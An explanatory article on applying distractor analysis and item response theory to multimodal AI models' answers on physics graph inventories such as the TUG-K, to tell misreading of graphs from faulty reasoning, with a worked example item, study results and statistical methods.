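# Distractor analysis and item response theory for telling misreading from faulty reasoning in multimodal models

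## Two ways to fail a graph question

Distractor analysis and item response theory are two methods from educational testing. Distractor analysis examines how many test-takers choose each wrong answer option (distractor) on a multiple-choice test, and whether weak and strong test-takers choose different ones. When many people choose the same distractor, they have usually made the same mistake. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that predict each response from the test-taker's ability and the properties of the item (the question with its figure and answer options). IRT places test-takers and items on one scale, so it can flag an item that a test-taker missed but most others of the same ability get right.

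Researchers developed distractor analysis and item response theory for student tests, and some now give the same tests to multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text. When a multimodal model answers a graph question wrongly, it may have misread the graph, or it may have read the graph correctly and reasoned badly. Either error can lead it to choose the same option, a problem that is rare with students.

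### Tests built from students' mistakes

A concept inventory is a research-based multiple-choice test of conceptual understanding whose wrong options reflect known student difficulties. More research goes into its options than into those of a teacher's own quiz. According to *Evaluating the Force Concept Inventory for different student groups* (2015), developers investigate what students think a question is asking and which answers they give most often, and usually base the distractors on common misconceptions. One example is the Force Concept Inventory, a test of basic Newtonian physics, on which a student with a low score tends to think about motion more like Aristotle than like Newton.

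The Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics (TUG-K) is a widely used inventory for graphs of motion. Its items use graphs of position, velocity or acceleration against time. Robert Beichner's *Testing student interpretation of kinematics graphs* (1994) introduced the test with 21 items covering seven objectives, such as finding an acceleration from a velocity-time graph. Beichner wrote some distractors to attract students with difficulties that earlier studies had reported, and based others on the most frequent mistakes a group of students made on open-ended questions. After trying out drafts on students and asking 15 science educators to criticize them, he gave the final version to 524 high school and college students who had already studied the topic. Their average score was 40%.

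The wrong answers from Beichner's students followed patterns. Some students treated a graph as a picture of the scene, as if a line going down meant an object going downhill. Some confused the slope of a line with its height. Many could find a slope only when the line passed through the origin. On one item of that kind, 73% answered correctly, compared with 21% and 25% on two items where the line did not pass through the origin. Maries and Singh (2016), in *Performance of Graduate Students at Identifying Introductory Physics Students' Difficulties*, report that on each of these two harder items, about 46% of the students chose the option that comes from dividing the vertical coordinate by the horizontal one. Another 16% to 19% chose the height of the line.

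Maries and Singh also asked 25 physics graduate students, most of them teaching assistants, to predict the most popular wrong answer to each question. Only 20% and 16% of them picked the division mistake on these two items. This is a fair argument for building distractors from data, since people who know the subject well are poor at guessing how beginners will go wrong.

According to PhysPort, a website that hosts physics assessments, the test grew to 26 items in 2010. Version 4.0 followed in 2017, with some items added, others removed, and distractors closer to the most frequent student ideas. Even so, few students choose some of the distractors. In *Visual attention while solving the test of understanding graphs in kinematics*, Klein, Lichtenberger and colleagues (2019) sorted the options by how often roughly 500 earlier students had chosen them, and classed those chosen by 10% or less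 as unpopular and rather implausible. They then tracked the eyes of 115 students taking the test. Students who answered wrongly spent more time looking at the popular distractors and less time on the correct option, which suggests that they found those distractors plausible.

In 1994, Beichner dropped one of his eight original objectives for the TUG-K, going from a point on a graph to its coordinates and back, because a pilot study showed that nearly all students could do it. That made sense for a test meant to uncover student difficulties, but it matters a good deal when the test-taker is a model. As a result, the TUG-K has no items devoted to plain graph reading, and its distractors mostly reflect the mistakes of people who can see where a line starts and ends.

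### An example item

Consider an item in the style of the TUG-K, though not taken from it:

> A velocity-time graph rises in a straight line from 2 m/s at 0 s to 8 m/s at 4 s. What is the acceleration at 3 s?
>
> A. 1.5 m/s²
> B. 6.5 m/s²
> C. 2.0 m/s²
> D. 0.75 m/s²

The test-taker sees the graph but not the description in the first sentence. Acceleration is the slope of a velocity-time graph, and because this line is straight, the slope at 3 s is the same as everywhere else. The velocity rises by 6 m/s over 4 s, so the acceleration is 1.5 m/s² and A is correct. Among the distractors, B is the height of the line at 3 s, C is 8 divided by 4, and D is the slope the line would have if it reached 8 m/s only at 8 s.

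### Telling the failures apart by what a model does

A model makes a perception failure when it takes wrong information from the figure, and a reasoning failure when it takes the right information but draws a wrong conclusion from it. Neither failure can be observed directly, so both definitions need to be tied to something observable.

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests reading and reasoning separately. The researchers had models write down what the image showed before solving the problem, and compared that reading with the true one. They then gave the models the true reading and checked whether they could solve the problem from it. They used Sudoku and a puzzle about coloring the nodes of a network because a short text can fully describe the images in these tasks. The graph in the example item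 can also be fully described in text, as "a straight line from 2 m/s at 0 s to 8 m/s at 4 s".

Suppose a model chooses C. If it writes that the line starts at 0 m/s and computes (8 − 0)/4, it has misread the graph but used the right method, and it should switch to A when given the correct reading. If it writes that the line runs from 2 to 8 m/s but still divides 8 by 4, its reasoning is at fault, and giving it the correct reading should not change its answer. Supplying the reading is a necessary check because a model's written explanation may not match how it got its answer.

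Wu and colleagues advise against relying on a simpler test, which skips the second run and checks whether the model reasoned correctly from its own reading, even if that reading was wrong. A model can score well on this test by misreading a hard problem as an easy one.

One answer can contain both faults. Arithmetic errors count as reasoning failures under the two-way definition, because the model had the right information and still reached a wrong conclusion. *ThinkWise* (2026), which presents a method for training models to judge when long reasoning is worthwhile, defines perception and reasoning errors in much the same way but puts calculation errors in a separate category.

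ChatGPT-4 and students have scored similarly on the TUG-K for different reasons. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) gave ChatGPT-4 the 26 items sixty times in October 2023, just after it gained the ability to process images. It averaged 41.7%, compared with 47% for a sample of 471 students. Polverini and Gregorcic then read 780 of its responses and judged the reasoning and the description of the graph separately. They warn that "reasoning" and "vision" are only shorthand for features of the text a model produces. The reasoning was correct in about 70% of responses and the description of the graph in 31%. Of the wrong answers, 59% combined sound reasoning with a faulty or missing description, while 10% had the opposite combination.

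In a small experiment, ChatGPT-4 answered an item about how far an elevator travels. Shown the graph, it proposed the right strategy every time but got the right answer 10% of the time. Given a written description instead, it was right in all sixty attempts. In the researchers' experience, students tend to have the reverse problem. Most see the graph well enough but do not know what to do with it.

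Models can also read a graph correctly and then reason wrongly from it. On another item, ChatGPT-4 correctly described a horizontal velocity line but concluded, against its own description, that the object had a constant non-zero acceleration. It answered that item correctly 5% of the time, compared with 70% of students. The main fault also varies between benchmarks. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual tasks, attributes 53% of 8,573 failed attempts by 24 models to perception, 41% to inferring what an image implies but does not show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On the undergraduate physics problems of *PhysUniBench* (2025), physics experts working with an AI labeling tool attributed 61.8% of errors to calculation. The categories differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results vary enough that the cause of each wrong answer needs checking.

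### Why the cause matters

The two failures call for different training. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, tried two kinds of help on questions that a model got wrong. In one, a stronger model described the image and the original model answered using that description. In the other, the original model described the image and the stronger model did the reasoning. The share of errors that each kind of help fixed shows how much the model could gain from better perception or better reasoning.

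Across four models and 17 benchmarks, whether better perception or better reasoning would help more depended on the model as well as the benchmark. On MME, a general benchmark, two models had more to gain from reasoning, one had about as much to gain from either, and one had much more to gain from perception. On MathVista, which most people would call a reasoning benchmark, all four had more to gain from perception. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers tended to bring smaller improvements where more of the errors came from perception.

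Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a correct reading earns the reward only if the reasoning after it is also correct, which makes the reward a weak signal about reading. In their experiments, the reward correlated with correct perception at 0.34 to 0.43 and with correct reasoning at 0.65 to 1.00. Adding a separate reward for accurate reading raised overall accuracy by up to 6 points. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from worked solutions, the problem was instead that the description of the image made up little more than 2% of the training text. Giving it more weight raised accuracy by up to 18 points. A developer who knew only that the model got its Sudokus wrong would have no reason to try either remedy.

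The distinction also matters to people who rely on a model, partly because they can sometimes repair a perception failure themselves. In *A Dialogue-Based Framework for Correcting Multimodal Errors in AI-Assisted STEM Education* (2026), three models averaged 96% on physics questions in text alone and between 64% and 89% on questions with images. Once the models received accurate descriptions of the images, they corrected all the visual errors. So a student who can see the graph can type in its numbers and try again. That does not help if the model reasons badly, or if the user is blind and wanted the model to read the graph.

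Perception failures are also easy to miss when a reader checks only the logic. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (2026) describes physics solutions that are coherent from line to line but start from a misread constant or graph.

The same risk arises when models grade graphs. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) had models grade synthetic kinematics sketches. One badly distorted velocity-time graph, with broken and branching lines, received full credit. We can't tell from the mark whether the model overlooked the breaks or noticed them and judged them harmless. Zammel and colleagues recommend that an instructor review every score, including full marks, before it becomes final.

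### What an accuracy score leaves out

Most evaluations of models report the percentage of right answers. Suppose three models each answer the example item ten times, and each chooses A four times. The first model puts its other six answers on B, the second on C and the third on D. All three score 40%. But the first keeps giving the height of the line instead of its slope, and the third keeps giving half the correct slope, which looks more like trouble with the axis. Because B, C and D all earn zero points, the score discards anything a developer or a teacher could have learned from which wrong answer each model chose.

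The problem remains even when scores are high. By mid-2025 the best models scored well above the student average on the TUG-K. In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) tested 15 models. OpenAI's o3 scored 88.5%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.2%, and the weakest model 16.9%. They scored only the final letter, and they acknowledge that a model may have chosen the correct option for the wrong reasons, or reasoned well and chosen a wrong one. The first is a real possibility, since almost half of ChatGPT-4's correct answers in the 2023 responses came with a faulty or missing description of the graph.

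## Choosing items and collecting answers

Comparing a model's answers to the same item with and without the figure can reveal far more than a single wrong answer, but only if the researcher plans the comparison before collecting data. The researcher first chooses an inventory, then checks whether its items and answer key were public before the model was trained, marks which items need the figure, prepares the input forms, shuffles the options, fixes the model's settings, and repeats each question.

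### Choosing an inventory

The TUG-K is the natural choice for graphs of motion, but its 26 items depend on the graph to different degrees, and a total score mixes them together. In *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2024) gave the test to eight chatbots, which averaged 95% on an item about choosing a suitable strategy and 5% on one about comparing the areas under several graphs.

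In a 2025 study, Polverini and Gregorcic tested 15 models on the TUG-K and inventories on electromagnetism, quantum mechanics and geometrical optics. Of the 102 items, 100 require the figure. In the electromagnetism test, 16 of the 31 items shared figures, so they first gave each of these items its own copy. They also dropped the optics test's follow-up questions about the test-taker's reasons and confidence.

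Separating items in this way helps with later analysis because most IRT models assume local independence, meaning that among test-takers of equal ability, the answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. When a model answers linked questions in a single response, one misreading can affect all of its answers. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, kept linked questions together in one image, which is closer to what a student sees but harder to analyze item by item.

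### Checking whether the test was public

Most inventories have circulated for years, so a model's training data may include their items. Kortemeyer and colleagues could not rule this out for GPT-4o. They thought it less likely that the model had learned the answers, because answer keys are usually published separately from the items.

The TUG-K is less protected. In the 2024 study, Polverini and Gregorcic noticed that Gemini and Copilot sometimes linked to a scan of the whole test with the correct answers marked. Copilot still scored only 26%, and the two Gemini chatbots scored 16% and 19%, while guessing among five options gives 20% on average. Exposure therefore does not guarantee a high score, but a later model may have made better use of the same scan.

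To judge whether a model may have seen a test in training, a researcher can compare the test's publication date with the model's training cutoff, the date its training data end, and search the web for the items and the key. The test's name should stay out of the prompt and the file names, because Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found in *Mirage* that mentioning a benchmark's name raised models' accuracy. It is safest to use unpublished items. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) did this with a test on relative motion in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*. Unpublished items also need protection during the study. Kortemeyer and colleagues used a university contract that barred the provider from training on their submissions.

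Having test items in the training data harms a study of wrong answers less than it harms a ranking of models, because a model that has memorized the answers will mostly get those items right. But those right answers can hide misreadings, and the remaining errors may not be typical of how the model fails on new graphs.

### Marking which items need the figure

Kortemeyer and colleagues sorted items by hand into three types: text only, with an image the test-taker could ignore, and with an image the test-taker had to consult. They gave GPT-4o 54 inventories in a total of 35 languages, ran each item three times, and collected 14,022 answers. The model got 81% right on text-only items and 79% on items with an unneeded image, so the mere presence of an image made almost no difference. It got 49% right on items with a necessary image.

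Bralin and Rebello (2026), in *Assessing AI in Introductory Physics Problem Solving*, found a smaller gap with a newer model. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 96% of the text-only problems in a physics textbook and 79% of those with images. In the chapter on motion along a straight line, the figures were 100% and 46%, though only ten of that chapter's problems had images.

Neither gap measures misreading, because problems that need a figure may also cover harder topics or take more steps. Separating these causes requires testing the same item in more than one form.

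People marking items by hand also miss cues that models can use. Asadi and colleagues removed the images and videos from six benchmarks and found that four leading models kept, on average, 70–80% of their accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average without access to the X-rays. A kinematics item with numerical options probably contains fewer such cues, but it is still worth testing.

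*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) describes a strict test that replaces each image with a blank white canvas and drops the question if any of the models still answers it correctly. This suits a benchmark with thousands of questions, but on a 26-item inventory it would throw out good items because of lucky guesses. If three models each guessed once at random among five options, at least one would be right 49% of the time.

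For a short inventory, it makes more sense to keep the item and record how often each model gets it right without the figure. If a model chooses 1.5 m/s² for the example item without seeing the graph, giving the same answer with the graph is no evidence that it read the graph, whether the first answer came from a cue, memory or luck.

### The input forms

Including or omitting the figure and the question text independently gives four input forms. A fifth form replaces the figure with a written description. Every form includes the answer options, because the model cannot choose a distractor without them.

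| Input form | What the model receives | What a correct answer may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Figure and text | Graph, question, options | Correct reading and reasoning, or a cue, memory or luck |
| Figure only | Graph, options | A question that the graph and options give away |
| Text only | Question, options | A cue in the wording, memory or luck |
| Neither | Options | A cue in the options, memory or luck |
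| Description and text | Description, question, options | Sound reasoning from a correct reading, or a cue, memory or luck |

The most informative comparison is between the figure-and-text form and the description-and-text form, because it shows whether giving the model a correct reading of the graph fixes a wrong answer. The remaining forms test whether the model needed the graph or the question at all. In the example item, much of the question can be inferred from the figure-only form. The options are all in m/s², so the question must be about acceleration, and because the line is straight, the missing time makes no difference.

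Leaving out the figure without telling the model gives a better estimate of how far it can get from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did worse when they told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. But when the image was silently removed, the models they tested often described one anyway, so a text-only answer may rest on an invented graph, which is a different fault from misreading a real one.

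Most inventory studies upload a screenshot that contains both the question and the graph. Polverini and Gregorcic (2023) found no problems with how ChatGPT-4 read the words in such screenshots. For comparing input forms, however, it is better to crop the screenshot to the graph and type the question, so that removing the figure changes nothing else. This does not work for TUG-K items whose options are graphs, because removing the figure also removes the options, and a description that replaces the figure has to cover every option.

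### Writing the description

A description should give the model the reading but not the inference. For the example item, this is enough:

> The vertical axis shows velocity in m/s and the horizontal axis shows time in s. A straight line runs from 2 m/s at 0 s to 8 m/s at 4 s.

The description omits the slope because finding it is the task. It also leaves out the 6 m/s rise in velocity, since a test-taker who chooses C has skipped the subtraction that produces that number. It doesn't state the velocity at 3 s, which would give the model the number in distractor B. It must include the word "straight" because many curves join the same two end points, and their slopes at 3 s differ.

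Replacing a graph with a description can easily change the task. For the elevator item, which ChatGPT-4 solved every time from a description, this removed the difficulty of reading the graph but added a step of arithmetic. Polverini and Gregorcic described the first part of the graph as a straight line from the origin to 5 m/s at about 3.75 s, and the question was about the first three seconds. Someone looking at the graph could see that the line passes through 4 m/s at 3 s, whereas ChatGPT-4 had to calculate it.

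They point out that there are endless ways to describe a graph, and each leaves something out or adds something. One check is to ask a colleague to draw the graph from the description and compare the drawing with the original. Another is to try two wordings, because models can react strongly to a single word. When Tufino and colleagues translated one of their items from Italian using the word "comoving", GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of runs, although 87% of students had answered it correctly. When they used "attached" instead, the model was right 80% of the time.

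### Shuffling the options and fixing the settings

A model that is unsure may favor a certain letter or position, which can make a distractor look popular regardless of its content. The remedy is to put each option in each position equally often and to record which option the model chose rather than its letter. With four options, the number of runs must be a multiple of four, such as 32 rather than 30.

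The large inventory studies used screenshots with the options in their original order. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that when all three of GPT-4o's answers to an item were wrong, they were identical 53% of the time, compared with about 6% for random choices among four distractors. Either a repeated mistake or a bias toward one option letter would produce this pattern.

Letting the model reject every option also helps. Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) told the models to answer N if none of the options was correct, and scored N as wrong, but a diagnosis should treat N as a separate category. A model that misreads a graph may calculate a number that is not among the options. If it then has to pick the nearest one, that distractor does not represent its mistake.

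Researchers should record the exact model version, the date, the prompt and any tools the model could use, because a product's name doesn't fully identify what they tested. In spring 2024, Copilot and ChatGPT-4 scored 26% and 42% on the TUG-K, although both ran on GPT-4. Each run should start in a new conversation with memory off.

Temperature and reasoning effort deserve particular care. Temperature controls how much the model's answers vary at random, and several studies set it to 0.7. Reasoning effort controls how much the model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so Tufino and colleagues could fix it for GPT-5.2 only by switching reasoning off. The model averaged 73% with reasoning off and 85–86% with it on. Reasoning effort changed which items the model failed as well as how many. One item went from 7% to 90% at high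 effort, while another stayed near zero at every level.

Even with a complete record, others may not be able to repeat the study if a model is no longer available. One of the models that Tufino and colleagues tested had been out for less than four months when Google withdrew it.

### What repeats can show

Models do not always give the same answer twice, so one run per item is not enough. Suppose a model gives the same answer in all 30 runs. If it had a probability *p* of answering differently each time, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls below 5% only when *p* is above 9.5%. At 95% confidence, the model could therefore still give other answers up to about 10% of the time. This limit is about 5% for 60 identical answers, 26% for ten and 63% for three. The margin is wider when answers are split. If a model chooses one distractor in 15 of 30 runs, its true rate of choosing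 that distractor could be about 18 percentage points higher or lower.

Polverini and Gregorcic cut the number of runs per item from 60 in 2023 to 30 in 2024 and ten in 2025, because they found that models mostly give the same answer each time. Ten runs are plenty for an average over 102 items, but rather few for deciding which distractor a model chooses most often on a single item.

A model can give consistent answers that are mostly wrong. In the 2025 study, Google's small Gemma 3-4b model scored 25% on the optics test, getting each item either right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

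Repeated runs also describe only one model under one setting. ChatGPT-4 answered one TUG-K item correctly in all 60 runs in October 2023, but in half of 30 runs in April 2024, after OpenAI had updated it. Its accuracy on another item rose from 13% to 77%. Its average score barely moved, from 41.7% to 42.4%, so the average alone would not have revealed either change.

Running a model more times does not make up for having few items, and thirty runs of one model are not equivalent to thirty test-takers. For o3 on the TUG-K, Polverini and Gregorcic report a standard error of 1.2 points, which covers only the variation between runs on the same 26 items. Bralin and Rebello ran 1,203 problems five times each and also included the variation between problems. They added an allowance for grading errors because GPT-5 had graded the solutions and they found errors in 14 of the 600 grades they checked.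 Their margins were 3 points for text-only problems and 4 points for problems with images.

### Results from the two large studies

Across all 102 items, the 15 models in the 2025 study by Polverini and Gregorcic (counting Gemini 2.5 Flash twice, with and without reasoning) scored between 21% and 76%. The average was 65% on electromagnetism, 63% on the TUG-K, 42% on quantum mechanics and 35% on optics. The best model overall, o3, also had the top TUG-K score but got only 45.5% on optics, so a model that does well on graphs of motion may still do badly on ray diagrams.

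In the study, one pass through the 102 items cost $4.68 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive model. At that price, running each of five input forms 30 times would cost about $700, though many models cost far less.

In the study by Kortemeyer and colleagues, GPT-4o averaged 71% across the inventories in English, with scores ranging from 27% on the same optics test to 97%. Language sometimes made a large difference. On the Force Concept Inventory, the model scored 74% in Portuguese but 20% in Punjabi, which is no better than guessing. Still, the same items tended to be hard in every language. When all three English answers to an item were wrong, only 18% of the answers in other languages were right, compared with 82% when all three were right. Since translation usually changes only the wording, the difficulty more likely lies in the figure or the physics.

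### TUG-K scores since 2023

| Study | Models | Runs per item | TUG-K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023 | ChatGPT-4 | 60 | 41.7% |
| Polverini and Gregorcic, 2024 | Eight chatbots | 30 | 15.6–58.6% |
| Polverini and Gregorcic, 2025 | 15 models | 10 | 16.9–88.5% |
| Stone and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-5 | 60 | 84% |

The scores from 2023 and 2024 are now useful mainly for showing how fast things changed. In the newest result, Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026) report in *AI is ready, but are the students?* that GPT-5 answered 15 of the 26 items correctly every time. GPT-5's average is a little below o3's, but the prompts differed, so their ranking means little.

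Item 14 went against the trend. ChatGPT-4 answered it correctly 82% of the time in 2023, but GPT-5 managed only 40%. Stone and colleagues attribute this to misreading the graphs among the answer options, although they analysed only accuracy and not the model's explanations. The drop began well before GPT-5. ChatGPT-4 was down to 37% by April 2024, and GPT-4o scored 17% a month later. Describing the answer graphs in words would directly test whether misreading is the cause.

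GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and there seem to be no published TUG-K scores for the models of late 2026. The closest evidence is from September 2026, when Zammel and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade synthetic graphs of motion. On a position-time graph that rose to a narrow peak and fell again, the model correctly withheld the points for a stop, explaining that a turning point is not a period of rest. On another graph, its slope estimates fitted the labeled axes. These examples were selected, and the grading instructions specified which features to look for, so the examples don't show how often the model would read a graph correctly on its own.

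## What a wrong option reveals

A model's choice of distractor is useful only if the researcher knows which errors lead to it. In distractor analysis, the researcher therefore lists every error that produces each option and labels each error as perception or reasoning before looking at the model's answers. The researcher then counts the model's choices and works out how strongly they favor one kind of failure over the other.

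Making the list before looking at the answers is useful because people tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. Maries and Singh interviewed six physics graduate students as they predicted the most popular wrong answers to the two harder slope items on the TUG-K. The graduate students began with mistakes a beginner might make, but these mostly led to numbers that were not among the options. They then worked backward from the options. Most soon recognized one option as the height of the line, settled on it and gave the rest little thought. When the interviewer asked how a student could arrive at the more popular distractor, which comes from dividing one coordinate by the other, most could not say.

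### Listing the errors

A more mechanical search avoids some of this. To solve the example item, a test-taker needs the label on the vertical axis and three numbers from the graph: the starting velocity (2 m/s), the final velocity (8 m/s) and the final time (4 s). An analyst can find perception errors by changing one of these readings at a time and solving the item correctly from there, and reasoning errors by keeping the readings and changing one step of the solution. Any result that matches an option goes in the table.

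| Option | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
|---|---|---|
| B. 6.5 m/s² | Reading the vertical axis as acceleration | Giving the height of the line at 3 s instead of its slope |
| C. 2.0 m/s² | Reading the starting velocity as 0, the final velocity as 10 m/s or the final time as 3 s | Dividing 8 by 4 without subtracting the starting velocity, or dividing the rise of 6 m/s by the 3 s in the question |
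| D. 0.75 m/s² | Reading the final time as 8 s, or either velocity as 5 m/s | Dividing the rise of 6 m/s by the final velocity |

Either a perception error or a reasoning error could lead to each distractor, but some of these errors are far-fetched. B most likely comes from reasoning, since confusing slope with height is a common mistake and the perception error would require misreading a printed label. D most likely comes from perception. A model could easily read the line as ending at 8 s, especially with an 8 on the other axis, whereas the reasoning error would be dividing a velocity by a velocity, which doesn't give an acceleration.

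Option C is the difficult one because two plausible errors lead to it. A model could misread the starting velocity as zero or forget to subtract it. Both errors give the same number, so we can't tell them apart from the answer alone.

Some of the most popular distractors on the TUG-K also fail to separate misreading from faulty reasoning. On two items of the 1994 version, 57% and 72% of students chose an option that would have been correct if the vertical axis had shown a different quantity. Beichner took this as a sign that students confuse position, velocity and acceleration. A model that understands these quantities could choose the same option because it misread the axis label.

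### Counting the choices

Suppose a model answers the example item 40 times, with the options shuffled, and chooses A ten times, B twice, C 28 times and D never. These counts are the basic data. Answers that match none of the options need a separate row, which should include the number the model calculated. In 2023, ChatGPT-4 did not settle on an option in 8% of its TUG-K responses, almost all of them on two items that require finding the area under a graph.

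With students, the next step is to compare the choices of weak and strong test-takers. Fusari, Bozzi and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Multiple-Choice Physics Test Using Classical Test Theory*, did this for 12 items and 1,048 first-year university students in Italy, Russia and Japan. They calculated the correlation between choosing each option and the total score. A good distractor should have a negative correlation, and they treat a value below −0.20 as a sign of a widespread misconception. One distractor on a thermodynamics item attracted 24% of students and had a correlation of −0.24. Another, on a mechanics item, attracted 23% and had a correlation of +0.06. The students who chose it scored slightly higher on average than those who didn't, which may mean the wording was ambiguous.

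These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The test's reliability, a measure of how consistently the items correlate with one another, was only 0.10, against a usual minimum of 0.70. Fusari and colleagues attribute this to the variety of topics. But even if 12 items were unrelated, each would correlate with the total score at about 0.29 because the total includes it. The correct options on this test average 0.30, only slightly higher. Leaving an item out of the total before calculating its correlations removes this effect. The total score on the TUG-K is a better basis for such correlations, since Beichner found a reliability of 0.83.

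For multimodal models, the comparison requires many different models, not repeated runs of one. It shows which models choose a distractor, but not why. The nominal response model relates each option to ability in more detail, but it has the same limitation.

Fusari and colleagues recommend replacing distractors that fewer than 5% of students choose. This common rule for student tests also needs changing before it is applied to models. On the TUG-K, students chose 19 of the 130 options less than 5% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 chose 61 that rarely. Replacing all 61 would mean rewriting much of the test to suit one model, and the next model might well have chosen some of the options removed.

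### Weighing the evidence

How far a choice should change a researcher's mind depends on how often each failure leads to it. Bayes' rule puts this into numbers:

> P(perception | option) = P(option | perception) × P(perception) ÷ [P(option | perception) × P(perception) + P(option | reasoning) × P(reasoning)]

Here P(perception) is the prior probability that a wrong answer comes from a perception failure, before we know which option the model chose. P(option | perception) is the probability that a model chooses that option after a perception failure. The result is the probability that the wrong answer comes from a perception failure, given the option the model chose.

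The probabilities in the next table are illustrative, not measured. They match the list of errors, so B mostly follows a reasoning error, D mostly follows a perception error, and C is common after either.

| Option | Chance after a perception failure | Chance after a reasoning failure | Probability of a perception failure, 50% prior | Probability of a perception failure, 80% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
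| B | 0.10 | 0.55 | 15% | 42% |
| C | 0.50 | 0.40 | 56% | 83% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.05 | 89% | 97% |

With even prior odds, C gives a posterior probability of 0.50 × 0.5 ÷ (0.50 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5), or 56%, which is only slightly above the prior of 50%. B and D shift the probability much more, in opposite directions.

With an 80% prior, answer C raises the probability by only three percentage points, to 83%. Readers could mistake the 83% for a diagnosis based on the model's answer, so anyone who reports it should also report the prior.

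The prior for an item should come from results on that item or very similar ones, and from the same version of the model. In the 2023 responses that Polverini and Gregorcic analyzed, 85% of ChatGPT-4's wrong answers came with a faulty or missing description of the graph, but that average hides large differences between items. On the item with the horizontal velocity line, ChatGPT-4's errors came from reasoning, so a prior of 80% or more for misreading would have led to the wrong diagnosis.

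The 85% also includes wrong answers with both faults, which made up 26% of the total. The formula assumes that each wrong answer has exactly one cause. If a model often misreads the graph and reasons badly on the same question, the formula needs a third category for both faults, with its own prior and probability of leading to each option.

Researchers have to estimate these chances from answers whose cause they have established in some other way, and there may not be many of those. Suppose the values for C came from 40 known perception failures, 20 of which led to C, and 40 known reasoning failures, 16 of which did. Each share would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the true chance of C could easily be higher after reasoning failures. The comparison for D would be more reliable, since 16 out of 40 against 2 out of 40 is a large difference even in small samples.

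Treating repeated answers to the same item as independent evidence is a more serious mistake. C is 1.25 times as likely after a perception failure as after a reasoning failure. If a model chose C 30 times and a researcher multiplied this ratio across all the runs, the odds of a perception failure would rise from even to about 800 to 1. That calculation would be right only if the cause were the same in every run and the model's choices were independent given that cause. But a model that fails to subtract the starting velocity in one run will probably do the same in the next and choose C again, so thirty such answers provide little more evidence about the cause than one does. A different item, on which the two errors lead to different options, would provide much more.

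### How concentrated the wrong answers are

The wrong answers may pile up on one distractor or spread over several. Bao and Redish (2001), in *Concentration analysis*, proposed a way to measure this for physics students. Another common measure is Shannon entropy:

> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of wrong answers that went to distractor i, and the sum runs over all distractors the model chose. Entropy is 0 bits when every wrong answer is the same. With three distractors, its maximum is 1.58 bits, when all three are chosen equally often.

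In the example with 40 runs, the model answered wrongly 30 times, choosing C 28 times and B twice. Those shares, 0.93 and 0.07, give an entropy of 0.35 bits. A second model whose wrong answers split 40%, 35% and 25% would have an entropy of 1.56 bits, almost the maximum. The first model is almost certainly doing something systematic, while the second may be guessing or making several different errors.

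The answers don't show which error the model is making. It may read the start of the line as zero every time, skip the subtraction every time, or do each about half the time, since both errors lead to C. Tufino and colleagues used entropy to show that models' answers are more concentrated than students'. They traced one of GPT-5.2's repeated wrong answers to a misread diagram and another to faulty physics. Entropy also doesn't depend on which distractor is the popular one. If the model had chosen D 28 times and B twice, the entropy would still be 0.35 bits, although D is much better evidence of a misreading.

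Low entropy is therefore most useful for deciding which errors to investigate next. If a model keeps making the same error, a researcher can change the item and see whether the error goes away, which is hard to do with an error that turns up once in 30 runs. The measure is only informative with a reasonable number of wrong answers, though, because a single wrong answer always has an entropy of zero, and two random choices among three distractors agree a third of the time.

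### Writing distractors for one type of error

If two types of error lead to C, a writer can remove the ambiguity by writing distractors that each match only one type. *EduDiag* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether multimodal models can trace a wrong answer back to the error behind it, contains about 8,000 wrong solutions sorted by type of error. Its *Appendix* defines five types: visual perception, calculation, reasoning, knowledge, and misinterpretation of the question. An AI model was given a question with its correct solution and wrote five wrong solutions, one for each type, each ending in a wrong answer. Human annotators then checked the logic and chose which solutions to keep. If the figure was read correctly, the last four types all count as reasoning failures under the two-way definition, but keeping them separate helps a writer think of more errors.

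A test-taker can choose a distractor because of an error other than the one on its label. One EduDiag question shows a chart of temperature and rainfall and asks for the climate. The correct answer is tropical rainforest, and the wrong answer is monsoon. In the benchmark's explanation, the student reads the chart correctly but overlooks that a monsoon climate has a dry season. When InternVL2-8B had to explain the same wrong answer, its solution misread the rainfall. Either explanation could be right for a particular test-taker.

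Some explanations fail simply because their arithmetic is wrong. Another question asks for two countries' trade balances, and the wrong answer leaves out the minus signs. The benchmark explains that the student subtracted exports from imports instead of the reverse. DeepSeek-VL-7B suggested that the student had added the two values, and wrote that 3.34 plus 3.79 is 0.45. Checking whether the proposed error produces the wrong answer catches mistakes like this. Tracing the error was the main difficulty across the 28 models tested, so a researcher should be careful about leaving this step to a model.

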